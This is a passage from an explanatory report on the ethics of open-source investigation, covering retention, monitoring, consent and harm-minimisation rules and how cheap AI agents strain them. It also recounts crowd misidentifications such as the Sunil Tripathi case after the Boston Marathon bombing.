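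One possible compromise is for an organisation to save a wide range of material at first, seal the archive, allow only a few named people to open it, and delete whatever proves irrelevant. The Protocol already recommends written policies on retention, deletion, access and sharing, which an organisation should adopt before it collects anything.

Under this compromise, someone could steal the archive before anyone has sorted it. Deletion can also cause trouble in court if nobody recorded who deleted what, when and why, and a deleted file might have helped the accused. *Closing cases with open-source* proposes a standing international body to standardise how investigators collect and use material posted online. Such a body might be able to run an archive like this, but a person using an agent at home probably wouldn't try.

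### Watching people over time

Monitoring somebody's posts for months reveals more than a single search does. Some jurisdictions require extra permissions and safeguards for persistent monitoring and for systematically collecting personal data and keeping it for a long time. The rules can also depend on who is monitoring. Koenig notes that police may need a warrant to monitor a social media page that a private investigator can monitor without one.

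The Protocol advises investigators to keep a list of the accounts and websites they monitor. For each one, the list should include the reason for monitoring it, the name of the person in charge, and how often someone checks it. Investigators should also record any automated tool they use.

Such a list assumes that somebody decided to watch each account. That was usually true when checking 200 profiles every morning would have taken much of an employee's day. An agent can check them quickly, and it might add the friends and relatives who reply to the posts to its list unless its instructions forbid this. A user who asks an agent about the same woman every day is also monitoring her, even if he thinks of each request as a separate search.

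This rule could work better than most under automation, because software can easily keep the list and require a reason for each name. But a user can type anything as the reason, so the list protects people only if someone else reads it and can order the monitoring to stop.

### Correcting mistakes

Under the principle of humility, investigators should recognise what they don't know, consult experts where necessary and take responsibility for their errors. If they find a mistake, they should correct it or report it to someone who can reduce the harm. Ideally, others also have a way to report errors, especially when the investigation is public.

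All this depends on the investigator finding out about the error. A newspaper that accuses the wrong man will probably hear from him, and it knows where it published the accusation. But the subject of a private dossier may never learn that it exists. The volunteers in the dossier study could object to errors only because the researchers showed them their dossiers. Even if a subject complains to the person who ordered the dossier, the complaint may not reach the agent's developer, and the agent may repeat the mistake for its next user.

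Unlike a newspaper, though, a developer can retrain its model. If agents keep mistaking pets' pages for relatives' profiles, retraining can make that error rarer for every user at once. This helps the people whom users investigate later, but it doesn't correct dossiers that users have already saved or passed on, and the company may not know who has them.

### Is the Protocol only for courts?

Gisela Pérez de Acha, an investigative reporter who has taught open-source reporting at Berkeley, thinks the Protocol is of little use to journalists. In PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), she argues that its language is hard for journalists to understand and that its stricter rules exist so that evidence will hold up at trial. She would keep its advice on safety, legality, bias, archiving and openness about methods, but drop data minimisation and the formal chain of custody.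 She says requiring these of a reporter on deadline produces "compliance theater rather than better journalism".

She proposes six commitments as a starting point. Journalists should not hack, break the law, take advantage of sources, or doxx people, which means publishing private or identifying information to harass, threaten or extort. They should verify material before publishing it and check their findings against other evidence. She cites a 2017 Bellingcat investigation that located an execution site from videos and satellite images, in which dark patches on the ground looked like blood. She argues that a journalist should treat such a finding as a lead and look for a witness or someone who had analysed the stains.

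OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley concede part of her case, acknowledging that their requirements may be stricter than is usual in journalism. They also left particular tools and platforms out of the Berkeley Protocol so that its principles would last as technology changed.

Pérez de Acha is persuasive on the chain of custody. A reporter checking a video before a six o'clock deadline gains little from a custody log, as long as she keeps a copy of the file. But a reporter covering a war may want the log, because her footage might become evidence years later.

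The case against minimisation is weaker. Pérez de Acha says that a journalist's concern is whether material is relevant to the story, but relevance is already a large part of the Protocol's test. Dropping minimisation would remove a reason for journalists to consider the privacy of people whose posts turn out not to matter. That loss was small when a reporter read sixty posts and forgot most of them. A newsroom that uses agents to read the posts of a whole movement, as BBC Eye did, could end up with a searchable archive on people who never appear in its story. The rule against doxxing restricts what journalists publish, so it wouldn't limit what they keep.

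The argument that the principles were meant to outlast particular tools only partly supports applying them to agents. An innocent person needs protection from a one-sided investigation whether a human or an agent carries it out. But OHCHR and the Berkeley centre were planning for human investigators with better tools, and relied on them to decide when to stop collecting, remember why, and answer for it in court. An agent can take over the collecting, but it can't answer for it in court.

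### Guidance on AI since 2025

As of December 2026, neither OHCHR nor the Berkeley centre appears to have issued an AI annex or a second edition of the Protocol. The closest thing to guidance from Berkeley is the November 2025 article by Torres Sepulveda and Yolum, which isn't official policy. They suggest that investigators are safer using generative AI only as an experiment, to learn what it can do.

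They also suggest that investigators without technical training could use generative AI to help build conventional machine-learning tools, which would avoid much of the problem with repeatability. For example, a language model might help write a program that sorts satellite images, and other people could then inspect the program and run it again. Agents have improved a great deal since the article appeared, but better performance doesn't resolve the concern about whether others can trace and repeat the work.

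OHCHR has written about AI more generally in a report on human rights and digital technologies, published on 18 June 2026 according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* explains that the report concerns the duties of states, which should keep checking AI systems for risks to human rights from development through to use, especially in policing, welfare, migration and the military. This advice would presumably apply to a police force that bought an investigative agent, but the report does not explain how an officer should use one.

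In May 2026, with OHCHR's support, a former special prosecutor from Mexico taught the Protocol to staff of Thailand's National Human Rights Commission (2026). The commission's summary of the session doesn't mention AI, but it advises investigators to choose tools whose use they can explain and whose results they can check, and to collect only what they need to establish the facts. A careful investigator could apply that advice to an AI agent, but she would have to decide for herself what counts as a sufficient explanation.

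*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* recommends, among other steps, training investigators in how language models behave and agreeing on a standard way to measure how often the models make things up during an investigation. Without such a measure, an investigator who used an agent would struggle to tell a court how often it makes things up.

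## How do investigators limit harm to the people they investigate?

Accurate findings can hurt people too. Suppose the investigator of the assault video correctly names the cyclist in her report and mentions that he rides past the same pharmacy every evening at six. The attacker now knows where to find him. *Harm minimisation* is the duty to foresee and reduce such harm to the subjects of an investigation, as well as to sources, victims and bystanders.

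The Berkeley Protocol places the duty to limit harm under its principle of dignity. Open-source researchers, journalists and specialists in wartime sexual violence have each worked out more detailed rules.

### Stating the purpose in writing

ObSINT's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023) sets out norms for researchers, mainly for investigations that end in publication. ObSINT is a working group whose members came from organisations such as EU DisinfoLab and the Centre for Information Resilience, according to DFRLab's *Enhancing Investigations with the ObSINT Guidelines* (2024).

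Before an investigation starts, the team writes a public-interest statement, which sets out how the work will serve the public and what it should achieve. ObSINT distinguishes the public interest, such as exposing corruption or crime, from what the public is merely interested in. Establishing when the attack happened would probably qualify if politicians are citing the video as proof of a crime wave, but identifying a man because two million people want to know who he is would not. The team rereads the statement as the work goes on, so an investigator who finds herself looking through the cyclist's divorce records can check whether they serve the stated purpose.

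The team also writes a risk assessment, which covers its own members, the people in the data and the danger of spreading harmful material further. Before publication, someone reviews the report for privacy and removes any personal information that the public-interest purpose doesn't require. In the report on the assault video, the reviewer would keep the pharmacy sign, because it is needed to establish the location, but remove a passer-by's face. After publication, the team follows up on the report's effects, including unintended ones, and corrects its mistakes.

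These steps are sensible, but investigators judge their own compliance, and someone who has already decided to investigate will usually conclude that her work serves the public. ObSINT also offers no evidence that teams that follow the steps do less harm than teams that don't.

### Journalism's harm rule

"Minimize Harm" is one of four principles in the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association. SPJ members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% in favour, and it keeps all four principles, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

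In the 2014 edition, SPJ told journalists that the principle meant balancing the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort, and taking particular care with children, victims of sex crimes and people unable to give consent. It said that legal access to information did not by itself justify publishing it. It also recognised that private people have a stronger claim than public figures to control information about themselves.

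The rule allows some harm. A newspaper can expose a corrupt mayor even if it expects him to lose his job, because his removal serves the public. Publishing his daughter's medical history with the story would hurt her without telling readers anything more about his corruption.

SPJ's code is voluntary, and it doesn't define who counts as a journalist. One reason for the revision was the growing number of independent "creator journalists", whom SPJ also hopes to guide (Noveck, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, 2026). Liz Kelly Nelson, who founded an organisation that supports them, told CJR she wasn't sure how relevant the code still was. If people who publish news for a living may ignore the code, someone who asks an AI agent about a neighbour has even less reason to consult it.

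### Consent when the evidence is already public

In 2014, a video of men sexually assaulting a woman in Cairo's Tahrir Square spread around the world. YouTube at first refused to take it down, and millions of people watched it. The woman had little or no control over who saw it. Courts later sentenced seven men to life in prison for assaults in the square that day, including the assault in the video.

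Koenig, Ghaly and Levine (2024), in *Merging Responsibilities*, use this case to argue that investigators need consent even for material that is already online. It is obvious whose consent an investigator needs for an interview, but less obvious for a video, which may involve a victim, a perpetrator, bystanders, the person who filmed it and the person who posted it. Some of these may be the same person.

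Whose consent to seek depends on what the video shows and how the investigator plans to use it. If a bystander filmed a rape and a prosecutor wants to show the footage in court, the victim's consent matters most. If a perpetrator posted a video of himself boasting about the crime, the prosecutor doesn't need his permission, though she should still restrict who sees it because others might retaliate against his family. Most investigators wouldn't ask anyone before using a video only as a lead, for example to find out what physical evidence to look for. A platform's terms of service don't show that the people in a video consented, because the terms rely on the person who posted it to have obtained everyone's agreement.

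Asking a victim for consent can itself be dangerous, because a violent partner or a relative may read the victim's messages. Investigators should therefore avoid asking over social media, and should never ask in a public reply. Whoever asks needs training in working with survivors. They should explain who will see the material and what could go wrong, and the victim can withdraw consent later. If others learn of the sexual violence, relatives may kill the victim in the name of honour, and a state that bans homosexuality may imprison or execute a man whom other men have raped (Koenig, 2025, *Digital Investigations of Systematic and Conflict-Related Sexual Violence*).

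Koenig and colleagues maintain that investigators need a victim's consent however valuable the evidence is, yet they accept that some victims are dead or impossible to reach. Taken literally, the consent requirement would rule out footage of a victim whom the attackers later killed, and so would benefit the worst perpetrators. The Murad Code, a voluntary code of minimum standards for handling survivors' information, has a more workable rule. When information comes from somewhere other than the survivor, practitioners should either verify the survivor's consent or reduce the risks of sharing the information.

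The *Open-Source Practitioner's Guide to the Murad Code*, from the Institute for International Criminal Investigations and Berkeley's Human Rights Center, adapts the code's standards to online work, including for investigators who come across material about sexual violence by accident. The Centre for Information Resilience, which uses the guide, describes its practice in *A milestone in standards for CRSV investigations*. The centre cites "Add value, or don't do it" as the code's first principle, so its staff must explain why an investigation is necessary and whether another organisation is better placed to do it. The centre almost never contacts survivors directly and rarely publishes material about sexual violence.

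The centre also rarely finds footage of the assaults. Instead, it uses satellite images and social media to monitor detention sites that survivors have already identified, and works out which units and commanders were there. This can produce evidence against the people responsible without anyone having to circulate images of a victim.

### Names, contact and referral

Investigators treat officials differently from private people, who have no public office or role that would justify scrutiny. Suppose a police officer stands in the background of the assault video and does nothing. The public has a good claim to know which force he belongs to, and perhaps his name. A woman waiting for a tram nearby has no public role that would justify identifying her. Koenig and colleagues would give bystanders nearly the same protection as victims, with possible exceptions for police, public officials and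 people who may have taken part in the crime.

People who appear in an investigation by chance can face risks that an outsider wouldn't notice. A bystander may be at a banned protest, or may not be wearing a headscarf in a country that requires one. The person who posted a clip may have used a coded caption to hide that it shows a gay-friendly venue. An investigator can blur faces and remove commenters' names and profile pictures, but she has to understand the place well enough to see what else might expose someone.

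Investigators should leave out a person's name if the finding doesn't depend on it. They can show that a video's caption gives the wrong date without identifying anyone, but they can't explain that a mayor's brother won a council contract without saying who he is. Removing a name doesn't always protect the person, because readers can combine other details to identify them, which is known as the mosaic effect. Koenig warns that a harmless-looking detail in a report may be the last one a skilled reader needs. Using initials, for example, would do little to protect the only remaining member of an ethnic group in a region.

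The rules on contact are less uniform. ObSINT opposes deception in collecting data but allows "sock puppets", accounts under invented identities, to protect researchers. Presumably, a researcher may use a false name to view a page safely but not to persuade a stranger to accept a friend request. Investigators of sexual violence have strong reasons not to contact a victim themselves. Reporters, however, normally ask for a response before accusing someone. This can prevent a misidentification, because a person who was somewhere else at the time can say so.

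When investigators find a lead they can't safely pursue, they should pass it to a competent body instead of posting it. The Centre for Information Resilience talks to UN bodies, national officials and local organisations in advance and arranges a secure way to hand over data. In 2012, a journalist instead reposted a video of a rape, hoping readers could help identify the attackers. Critics objected that this could add to the victim's trauma.

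An official body isn't always competent. Koenig describes videos from Iran in which security forces attack women over "improper hijab". Sending those videos to the Iranian police could help the attackers find the women. Volunteer groups follow the same rule of going to an official body when they refer names to police, and it protects people only if the police are trustworthy.

### Where the professions disagree

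Open-source investigators come from several professions whose duties conflict. Koenig explains that in the United States, social scientists must do no harm, and must maximise the benefits of their research while minimising potential harms. Journalists must find and report the truth. Lawyers' duties vary, but most of their codes put the interests of clients and the legal profession first.

Suppose the second clip of the assault shows the cyclist shouting a racist insult before the first blow. A journalist, a social scientist and a lawyer would each handle it differently under their profession's rules. A journalist who had reported an unprovoked attack would want to publish the clip because her first story misled people. A social scientist studying street violence would record the insult but give the cyclist a pseudonym, since her research doesn't depend on who he is. The attacker's lawyer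 would play the clip in open court, even if it damaged the cyclist's reputation.

Journalists prefer to name their sources, while social scientists often keep them anonymous. Journalists are often not allowed to misrepresent who they are, but human rights researchers may use an invented persona. People within one field disagree too. While the guide to the Murad Code was being prepared, some experienced investigators feared that it would encourage untrained people to look for evidence of sexual violence. Others, just as experienced, wanted as much evidence as possible because convictions were so rare.

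Each profession's freedoms are acceptable because editors, opponents or courts check how its members use them. Someone using an AI agent at home could claim both the reporter's freedom to publish and the lawyer's freedom to take sides, with no editor or judge to check them. A developer who wanted an agent to follow "investigators' ethics" would first have to choose which profession's ethics to apply.

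### What an agent would need to know

Most of these rules require the investigator to know why someone wants the information and what will happen once they have it, but an AI agent often has neither piece of information.

| Rule | What the investigator must know | What an agent usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the public interest | Why someone wants the work done | The reason the user gives, if any |
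| Protect private people | Whether the subject holds office or power | Public records, which often settle it |
| Leave out unnecessary names | What the finding is and who will read it | The finding, but rarely the readership |
| Avoid dangerous contact | Who else reads the person's messages | Almost nothing |
| Refer leads to a competent body | Which body would protect the victim | General knowledge about the country |
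| Follow up | What happened after publication | Nothing, unless someone reports back |

Human investigators have some of the same gaps in knowledge as agents. A researcher in Berkeley, for example, can't tell whether a woman in Libya shares her phone with her husband. Koenig and colleagues advise investigators to err towards overestimating the danger when they are unsure, and a developer could give an agent the same default. An agent may also supply information that its user lacks about a country's laws or the meaning of a coded caption.

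An investigation's purpose is harder to check. Writing a public-interest statement used to make an investigator think about what she was doing, and it gave her colleagues something to object to. A language model can write a persuasive statement for almost any request in seconds, so the statement alone no longer shows that anybody considered whether the investigation was in the public interest.

Many of the norms also take effect only at publication. Koenig and colleagues suggest that the risks may be fairly small while investigators only collect and preserve material, and become more acute when they use it in court or in public. That is reasonable for a human rights organisation with a locked archive, but a stalker who orders a dossier on a former partner has no plans to publish it. She is in danger as soon as he reads her address, so a privacy review before publication would come too late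 even if he agreed to one.

### The safeguard nobody wrote down

Besides the written rules, a shortage of skilled labour limited how many people investigators could look into. The volunteers in the dossier study estimated that a person would need about 30 hours to compile a file like theirs. At that rate, three investigators each working 1,600 hours a year could produce 160 files a year. In a city of a million people, they would have to spend their time on those who seemed to matter most and would leave nearly everyone else alone.

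The written rules also worked largely because investigators could only do so many investigations. "Add value, or don't do it" is easy to follow when every investigation takes the place of another. A privacy review is manageable for 160 files, but with 16,000 somebody would probably start skipping it.

Limits on investigators' time and money never reliably protected people. A wealthy company could hire detectives, and a jealous man with free evenings could investigate someone himself. The same limits protected war criminals as well as private people, and they weakened some other safeguards. Seeking consent adds work for organisations with what Koenig and colleagues call "bare-bone budgets", and the Centre for Information Resilience admits that its busy teams struggle to find time for all the planning steps it has adopted.

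Still, the effort required prevented much casual and large-scale investigation, because most people who were just curious about a stranger wouldn't spend a week on it or pay a professional. Now that agents do the work quickly and for little money, much of that protection is gone. Investigators could use some of the time they save to do the neglected reviews, but nothing makes other users do the same.

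### Who gains from cheaper investigation

The same shortage of labour has left many crimes uninvestigated. Koenig and colleagues cite an estimate that for every reported case of sexual violence in conflict, another 10 to 20 go undocumented. Agents can't fix most of the causes, which include stigma, fear of retaliation and lack of access, but they could help where evidence exists and nobody has had time to examine it.

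Koenig thinks machine learning could be especially useful here. With suitable training data and expert oversight, models could learn the coded terms people use for sexual crimes, search large video archives and translate thousands of pages. They could also blur graphic images by default, so investigators see less disturbing material. These are expectations, not test results, and they depend on judges coming to trust the tools.

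Al Hassan's case at the International Criminal Court shows where such help might matter. A majority of the judges found that sexual violence took place in northern Mali, but in 2024 the court acquitted him of the sexual violence charges because the evidence didn't sufficiently connect him to the crimes. Prosecutors often struggle to prove this kind of connection, which can require comparing thousands of images for uniforms, unit patches and signs of rank. An agent could do that much faster, but nobody can say whether it would have changed this verdict.

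Small newsrooms could also benefit. A local paper with two reporters can't check 4,000 council contracts against a company register by hand, but an agent could produce a shortlist for them to verify. BBC Eye similarly used agents to read posts by Russian vigilantes. Chris Roberts, who helped lead the revision of SPJ's code, told Noveck that AI saves news organisations money but causes a lot of trouble if they don't use it effectively and ethically.

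Most of this work concerns officials, companies and military commanders. A rule that protects private people would still allow nearly all of it, so the work's benefits for accountability are a weak argument for letting AI agents investigate private people too.

The argument is stronger when the victim needs to identify a private person. Suppose an anonymous account keeps threatening a woman and the police do nothing. An agent that could identify the sender for a few dollars might be the only help she can afford. But a violent man could tell the same story to find a former partner who posts under a pseudonym, and an agent that helped everyone who told it would help him too. If the agent refused all such requests, it would abandon the woman.

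More investigation can also harm victims. In *Considerations for those collecting, investigating, and analysing open source information in Ukraine*, Easterday, Geis and Koenig recall that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, warned about "over-documentation". He pointed to Rohingya rape victims whom investigators had interviewed 10 to 15 times. Even an AI agent that only reads posts could help many more people find the same survivor and ask her to tell her story again.

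Koenig writes that some specialists in sexual violence also worry about digital evidence becoming common. It took years to persuade courts to accept a survivor's testimony without corroboration, and judges may start to expect digital evidence and treat cases without it as less reliable. A survivor whose attackers filmed nothing could then find it harder to convince a court than before.

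## Why do online crowds accuse the wrong person?

The rules for limiting harm assume that someone reviews a finding before the public sees it. But when thousands of people investigate a crime together on an open forum, every guess is public as soon as a user posts it. The best-documented failure of this kind followed the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, when internet users accused Sunil Tripathi, a missing student who had died a month before the attack.

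### How the crowd settled on Sunil Tripathi

Tripathi, a 22-year-old philosophy student at Brown University, about an hour south of Boston, had suspended his studies because of depression when he disappeared on 16 March 2013. His family turned to social media to find him, though Kelto's *3 Years After Boston Marathon Bombing* (2016) reports that they were somewhat reluctant to put their private life on Facebook. Their page drew nearly a quarter of a million views in its first week, according to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect* (2013), and national news outlets covered the search, so many strangers knew his face by mid-April.

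On 15 April, two bombs near the marathon's finish line killed three people and injured 264. The FBI asked the public for photographs and videos. The next day, a user of the website Reddit opened a subreddit, or volunteer-run forum, called r/findbostonbombers. Global News reported that it invited people to upload images that could be passed to the FBI. But its members also searched the pictures for suspects themselves, as did users of another forum, 4chan. Vice described the result as basically a list of "nonwhite males with backpacks who happened to be photographed". The New York Post then put two teenagers from that list, neither of whom had anything to do with the attack, on its front page under the headline "Bag Men".

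Shortly after 5 p.m. on 18 April, the FBI released images of two suspects, partly to quiet such rumours, according to GBH (2013), a Boston public broadcaster. The images were grainy, and people immediately tried to identify the suspects. At 7:39 p.m. a former high-school classmate of Tripathi's posted on Twitter that he looked like one of them, according to *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014). A Reddit thread soon asked, "Is missing student Sunil Tripathi Marathon Bomber #2?" Users connected the FBI's photos to an ABC News report about his disappearance, as Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* (2013) recounts. Some objected, including one who wrote, "Leave the missing guy alone."

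That evening, strangers filled the family's Facebook page with hateful messages, many arguing that a man with his name and appearance must be a Muslim terrorist. His relatives opened as many laptops as they could to delete the posts, and at about 10 p.m. they took the page down. At least one Twitter user found its disappearance "weird", so onlookers could treat even the family's attempt to protect itself as a clue.

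During the night the real bombers killed a police officer and fought a gun battle with police in Watertown, near Boston. People listened to police radio online and posted what they heard on Reddit. At 2:42 a.m. a Twitter user who had been following the Tripathi rumour praised the internet for passing a test of "be right, not first". One minute later he announced that Boston police had named two suspects, including Tripathi.

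The police had not said this. International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners* describes listening to the recording from just before the tweet a dozen times and hearing nothing resembling Tripathi's name. Volunteers who transcribed the night's radio traffic didn't find it either. The other name in the tweet belonged to nobody involved in the attack and seems to have come from a surname an officer spelled out over the radio for an unrelated reason.

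But the rumour spread much faster after the supposed police announcement. Starbird and colleagues counted 40 false tweets about Tripathi in one ten-minute period before it and 4,690 in another about twenty minutes later. On Reddit, the discussion turned into a "jubilant, congratulatory stream of comments" for the user who had first raised Tripathi's name, according to The Brown Daily Herald (2013). Staff at BuzzFeed and Politico helped spread the rumour, and at least one news programme broadcast it. Tripathi's sister received 58 calls from journalists between 3:00 and 4:11 a.m. By morning, about a dozen news vans had parked outside the family home in Pennsylvania.

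NBC reported before dawn that Tripathi was not a suspect. At about 6:45 a.m., eleven hours after the classmate's tweet, the FBI named the real bombers, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev.

When the calls stopped, Tripathi's family phoned every news outlet that had contacted them overnight to ask for help finding him, and most never called back. On 23 April his body was found in a river in Providence. He had killed himself around the time he went missing, so the accusation can't have contributed to his death, but it hurt the people who were still looking for him. His aunt told Kelto that anyone who searched for his name would always find the bombing too, although he had been "such a private person".

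Nhan and colleagues analysed the Reddit users' posts and concluded that the users neither solved the case nor gave the police significant help, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. The technology journalist Alexis Madrigal told GBH that the users had disrupted the official investigation, because the police had to deal with all the false suspects.

### Sydney and Providence

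In April 2024 a man stabbed six people to death at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, a suburb of Sydney. Before the police identified him, accounts on X, formerly Twitter, wrongly named a 20-year-old university student as the attacker. The next morning the Seven Network, one of Australia's main commercial broadcasters, repeated the student's name on air without anyone having checked it with the police, as had happened in Boston eleven years earlier. The network later apologised and reached a settlement with him.

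On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown, Tripathi's university. He wore a medical mask and switched the licence plates on his rental cars, and the police had only poor footage of him. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) found that social media users baselessly named a current Brown student as the killer. *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that they pointed to the student's ethnicity, his perceived political views and a supposed resemblance to a man in a police video. The student described "non-stop death threats and hate speech".

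The same week, a Reddit post helped solve the case. A local man had thought it odd that someone was walking back and forth near a car. On the Monday after the shooting, he wrote on Reddit that police should look into a Nissan with Florida plates. Other users urged him to tell the FBI, and on Wednesday he approached police officers in the street. Police then searched for the car in footage from licence-plate cameras, which had recorded it at least 14 times. They found the gunman dead in New Hampshire on Thursday. Rhode Island's attorney general said the tip "blew this case right open", and police also credited the post in an affidavit, according to *A Reddit post helped find MIT and Brown shooting suspect* (Diaz, 2025).

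The witness had seen something the police didn't know about, and he described it without naming anyone. The people who accused the student were only interpreting footage that the police had released, and they knew less about the case than the police did. There was a similar contrast in Boston. According to Nextgov, Reddit users found a clearer photograph of the younger bomber than those the FBI had released. Other people could check that photograph, but all they got from the thread about Tripathi was a name.

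### How a guess turns into an accusation

A crowd can only suggest people it has already seen. Before the FBI released its images, few people outside the Tsarnaevs' circle had any reason to think of them. The faces already in circulation were those of spectators who had been photographed and a student whose family had spent a month publicising his face. Comparing those faces more carefully would not have led anyone to the Tsarnaevs.

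Prejudice narrowed the list further. The crowd in Boston picked out nonwhite men with backpacks at an event where many people carried bags. In Providence, accusers treated a student's ethnicity as a reason to suspect him.

The crowd then took resemblance as evidence, although, as with the man in the grey jacket, a large population contains many innocent lookalikes. If one young man in 500 looks enough like a blurred picture for an acquaintance to remark on it, a region with a million young men has 2,000 of them. Even if the accused man's disappearance a month earlier made him ten times as likely as each of the other 1,999 to be the bomber, the chance that he was would still be only about 1 in 200. Murray Jennex, a crisis management expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013), said that in a crisis people "see trends and patterns that aren't really trends and patterns".

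Agreement between people made the resemblance look more convincing. A follow-up study, *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015), found that another user, who warned that the photos were too grainy to be sure, had made the comparison one minute before the classmate did. The two seem to have noticed the likeness independently, but their agreement was weak corroboration because one had been at school with Tripathi and the other had presumably learned of him from the search. Two people who already have the same face in mind can easily see it in the same blurred image.

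Most of the later agreement wasn't independent. Maddock and colleagues found that 77% of the tweets they classified about Tripathi were retweets, so a reader who saw the name a hundred times had probably seen only a few distinct claims. Journalists made this worse by repeating the name they had found on Twitter, because Twitter users could then reasonably assume that a newsroom had confirmed it. The supposed police announcement likewise appeared to add a second, official source to what was still one guess.

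People who guessed wrong also faced almost no consequences. A Reddit user who named the bomber first would have become famous on the site, while one who named an innocent man could stay anonymous. Some people apologised, including a social-media editor at Newsweek and The Daily Beast who had spread the false report about the police radio. But Tripathi's sister told Mother Jones that her family had heard nothing from news organisations whose staff had pushed the claim. Public anger fell largely on Reddit as a whole. *Run Amok* (Tapia, LaLone and Kim, 2014) scored the emotional tone of 39,435 tweets that mentioned Reddit and found that it turned negative from 19 April. Anger at the site gave individual users little reason to be careful next time. The student in Sydney could obtain a settlement from a broadcaster, which had a known address and a reputation to protect, but he had much less chance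 of getting anything from the accounts that started the rumour.

### Do corrections catch up?

Some people hoped that crowds would fix their own mistakes. Mendoza and colleagues studied Twitter after the 2010 earthquake in Chile and found about one correction for every false tweet. Starbird and colleagues later tested the idea on the Boston bombing. They collected 10.6 million tweets that contained words such as "boston", "bomb" or "marathon", and picked out three false rumours. They read every distinct tweet about each rumour, classified it as misinformation, a correction or something else, and gave all its copies the same label.

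| Rumour | False tweets | Corrections | False tweets per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 |
| US special forces or private security agents carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 |

Users corrected the Tripathi rumour far more than the other two. Maddock and colleagues found that it was also the only one of the four rumours they studied in which corrections eventually outnumbered false tweets. So corrections don't always travel less far than rumours, but in this case they outnumbered the false tweets too late to spare the family that night.

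The five-to-one ratio probably understates how far false tweets outnumbered corrections that night, because it includes corrections posted long after the false tweets had faded, when people were discussing what had gone wrong. The imbalance must have been greater while journalists were phoning Tripathi's sister. Corrections rose towards the level of the false tweets when users began to quote NBC, and passed it at 6:48 a.m., as users shared an Associated Press report that named a Tsarnaev brother. The crowd spread the correction, but reporters and investigators had supplied it. In Providence, the false accusation circulated for days because the police took that long to find the gunman.

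Maddock and colleagues also tracked how people worded the claim. In the first few hours, 520 of the first 725 tweets speculated that Tripathi might be the bomber. After the false police announcement, users dropped the doubt. Across the whole period, 19,024 tweets stated the claim as fact, 2,620 speculated, and 1,222 passed it on with some hedge. Four in five of the tweets that stated it as fact were retweets, compared with half of those that questioned it. Someone who wrote "maybe" at eight in the evening could therefore have helped start a rumour that others were repeating as fact by three in the morning.

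These studies count tweets, not readers, and cover only one platform. The collection also missed any tweet that mentioned Tripathi without one of the search words, and it broke down several times. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the missing tweets would have to be very lopsided to turn five to one into an even balance. A separate study of nearly 8 million tweets about the bombing also found more rumour than fact. It classified 29% as rumours or fake content and only 20% as accurate factual information, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013). The rest were mostly opinions.

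### Crowds that worked under rules

After a mob stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, volunteers who became known as the Sedition Hunters set out to identify the participants, who numbered 2,000 by one estimate. They worked from news footage, photographs and social media posts, including many in which people had filmed themselves inside the building. They mapped videos that carried location data, and later built a searchable database of faces to find the same person across a vast amount of footage.

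The volunteers usually gave an unidentified man a nickname based on his clothing. They followed a distinctive hat or jacket from one video to the next until the wearer's face was clear or he did something that revealed who he was. They then looked for further support, such as a photograph on his own account of him wearing the same jacket. The community's main accounts asked people to send names to the FBI instead of posting them publicly. An agent could then check a name against records the volunteers couldn't see, and needed a judge's approval before making most arrests. But the community was loosely organized and had no single standard of proof that every volunteer had to meet.

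One of the best-known errors came in the first days after the attack, before these habits were established. A video showed a man in a hat with the letters "CFD" throwing a fire extinguisher at police. The letters were a real clue, but social media users accepted the first interpretation that led them to a name. They decided that the letters stood for the Chicago Fire Department and accused one of its retired members, who had been in Chicago on the day of the attack. He received threats. Prosecutors later charged a retired firefighter from Chester, Pennsylvania.

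Trace Labs, a Canadian non-profit organisation, runs online contests in which teams of volunteers look for information about real missing people, in cases where the police have already asked for the public's help. Contestants may use only public material. They may not contact the missing person, relatives or friends, or try to log in to anyone's account. They must give a source for each finding and explain why it matters, and a volunteer judge decides whether to accept each finding. Trace Labs passes the results to the police and doesn't publish them.

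The contestants start with a missing person's name, so they can't accuse a stranger in the way that Reddit users accused Tripathi. They can still make mistakes, such as submitting the profile of someone else with the same name. Judges are there partly to catch such errors. They have some reason to be strict, because teams earn points for each accepted finding and might otherwise submit anything plausible.

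Neither Trace Labs nor the Sedition Hunters appears to have published an error rate. Both have good reputations partly because they have had no public disasters, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they send their results to the police privately. If a volunteer gave the FBI a wrong name and an agent discarded it, the public would not know.

### How much did the rules matter?

The Sedition Hunters had several advantages unrelated to rules over the online crowd that searched for the Boston bombers. They could spend months on one face, while the FBI named the Boston bombers only about thirteen hours after releasing images of them. They had an enormous archive of footage from many angles, often sharp enough to show a logo. They also had better odds, because they were looking for roughly 2,000 people who had all been at the same building on the same afternoon, many of whom had boasted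 about it online, while the Boston crowd was looking for two men who could have been almost anyone.

The Boston crowd had rules too. Reddit had banned posting personal information several years earlier because, as the company said in an apology quoted by The World (2016), efforts to identify strangers "frequently result in witch hunts". The moderator of r/findbostonbombers referred to a stricter local rule against posting personal information before confirmation. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, told BuzzFeed News (*Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*) that the main thread naming Tripathi was outside that subreddit, and that closing the subreddit would not have helped him. A user stopped by a strict moderator in one forum could post in another, or on Twitter, within a minute.

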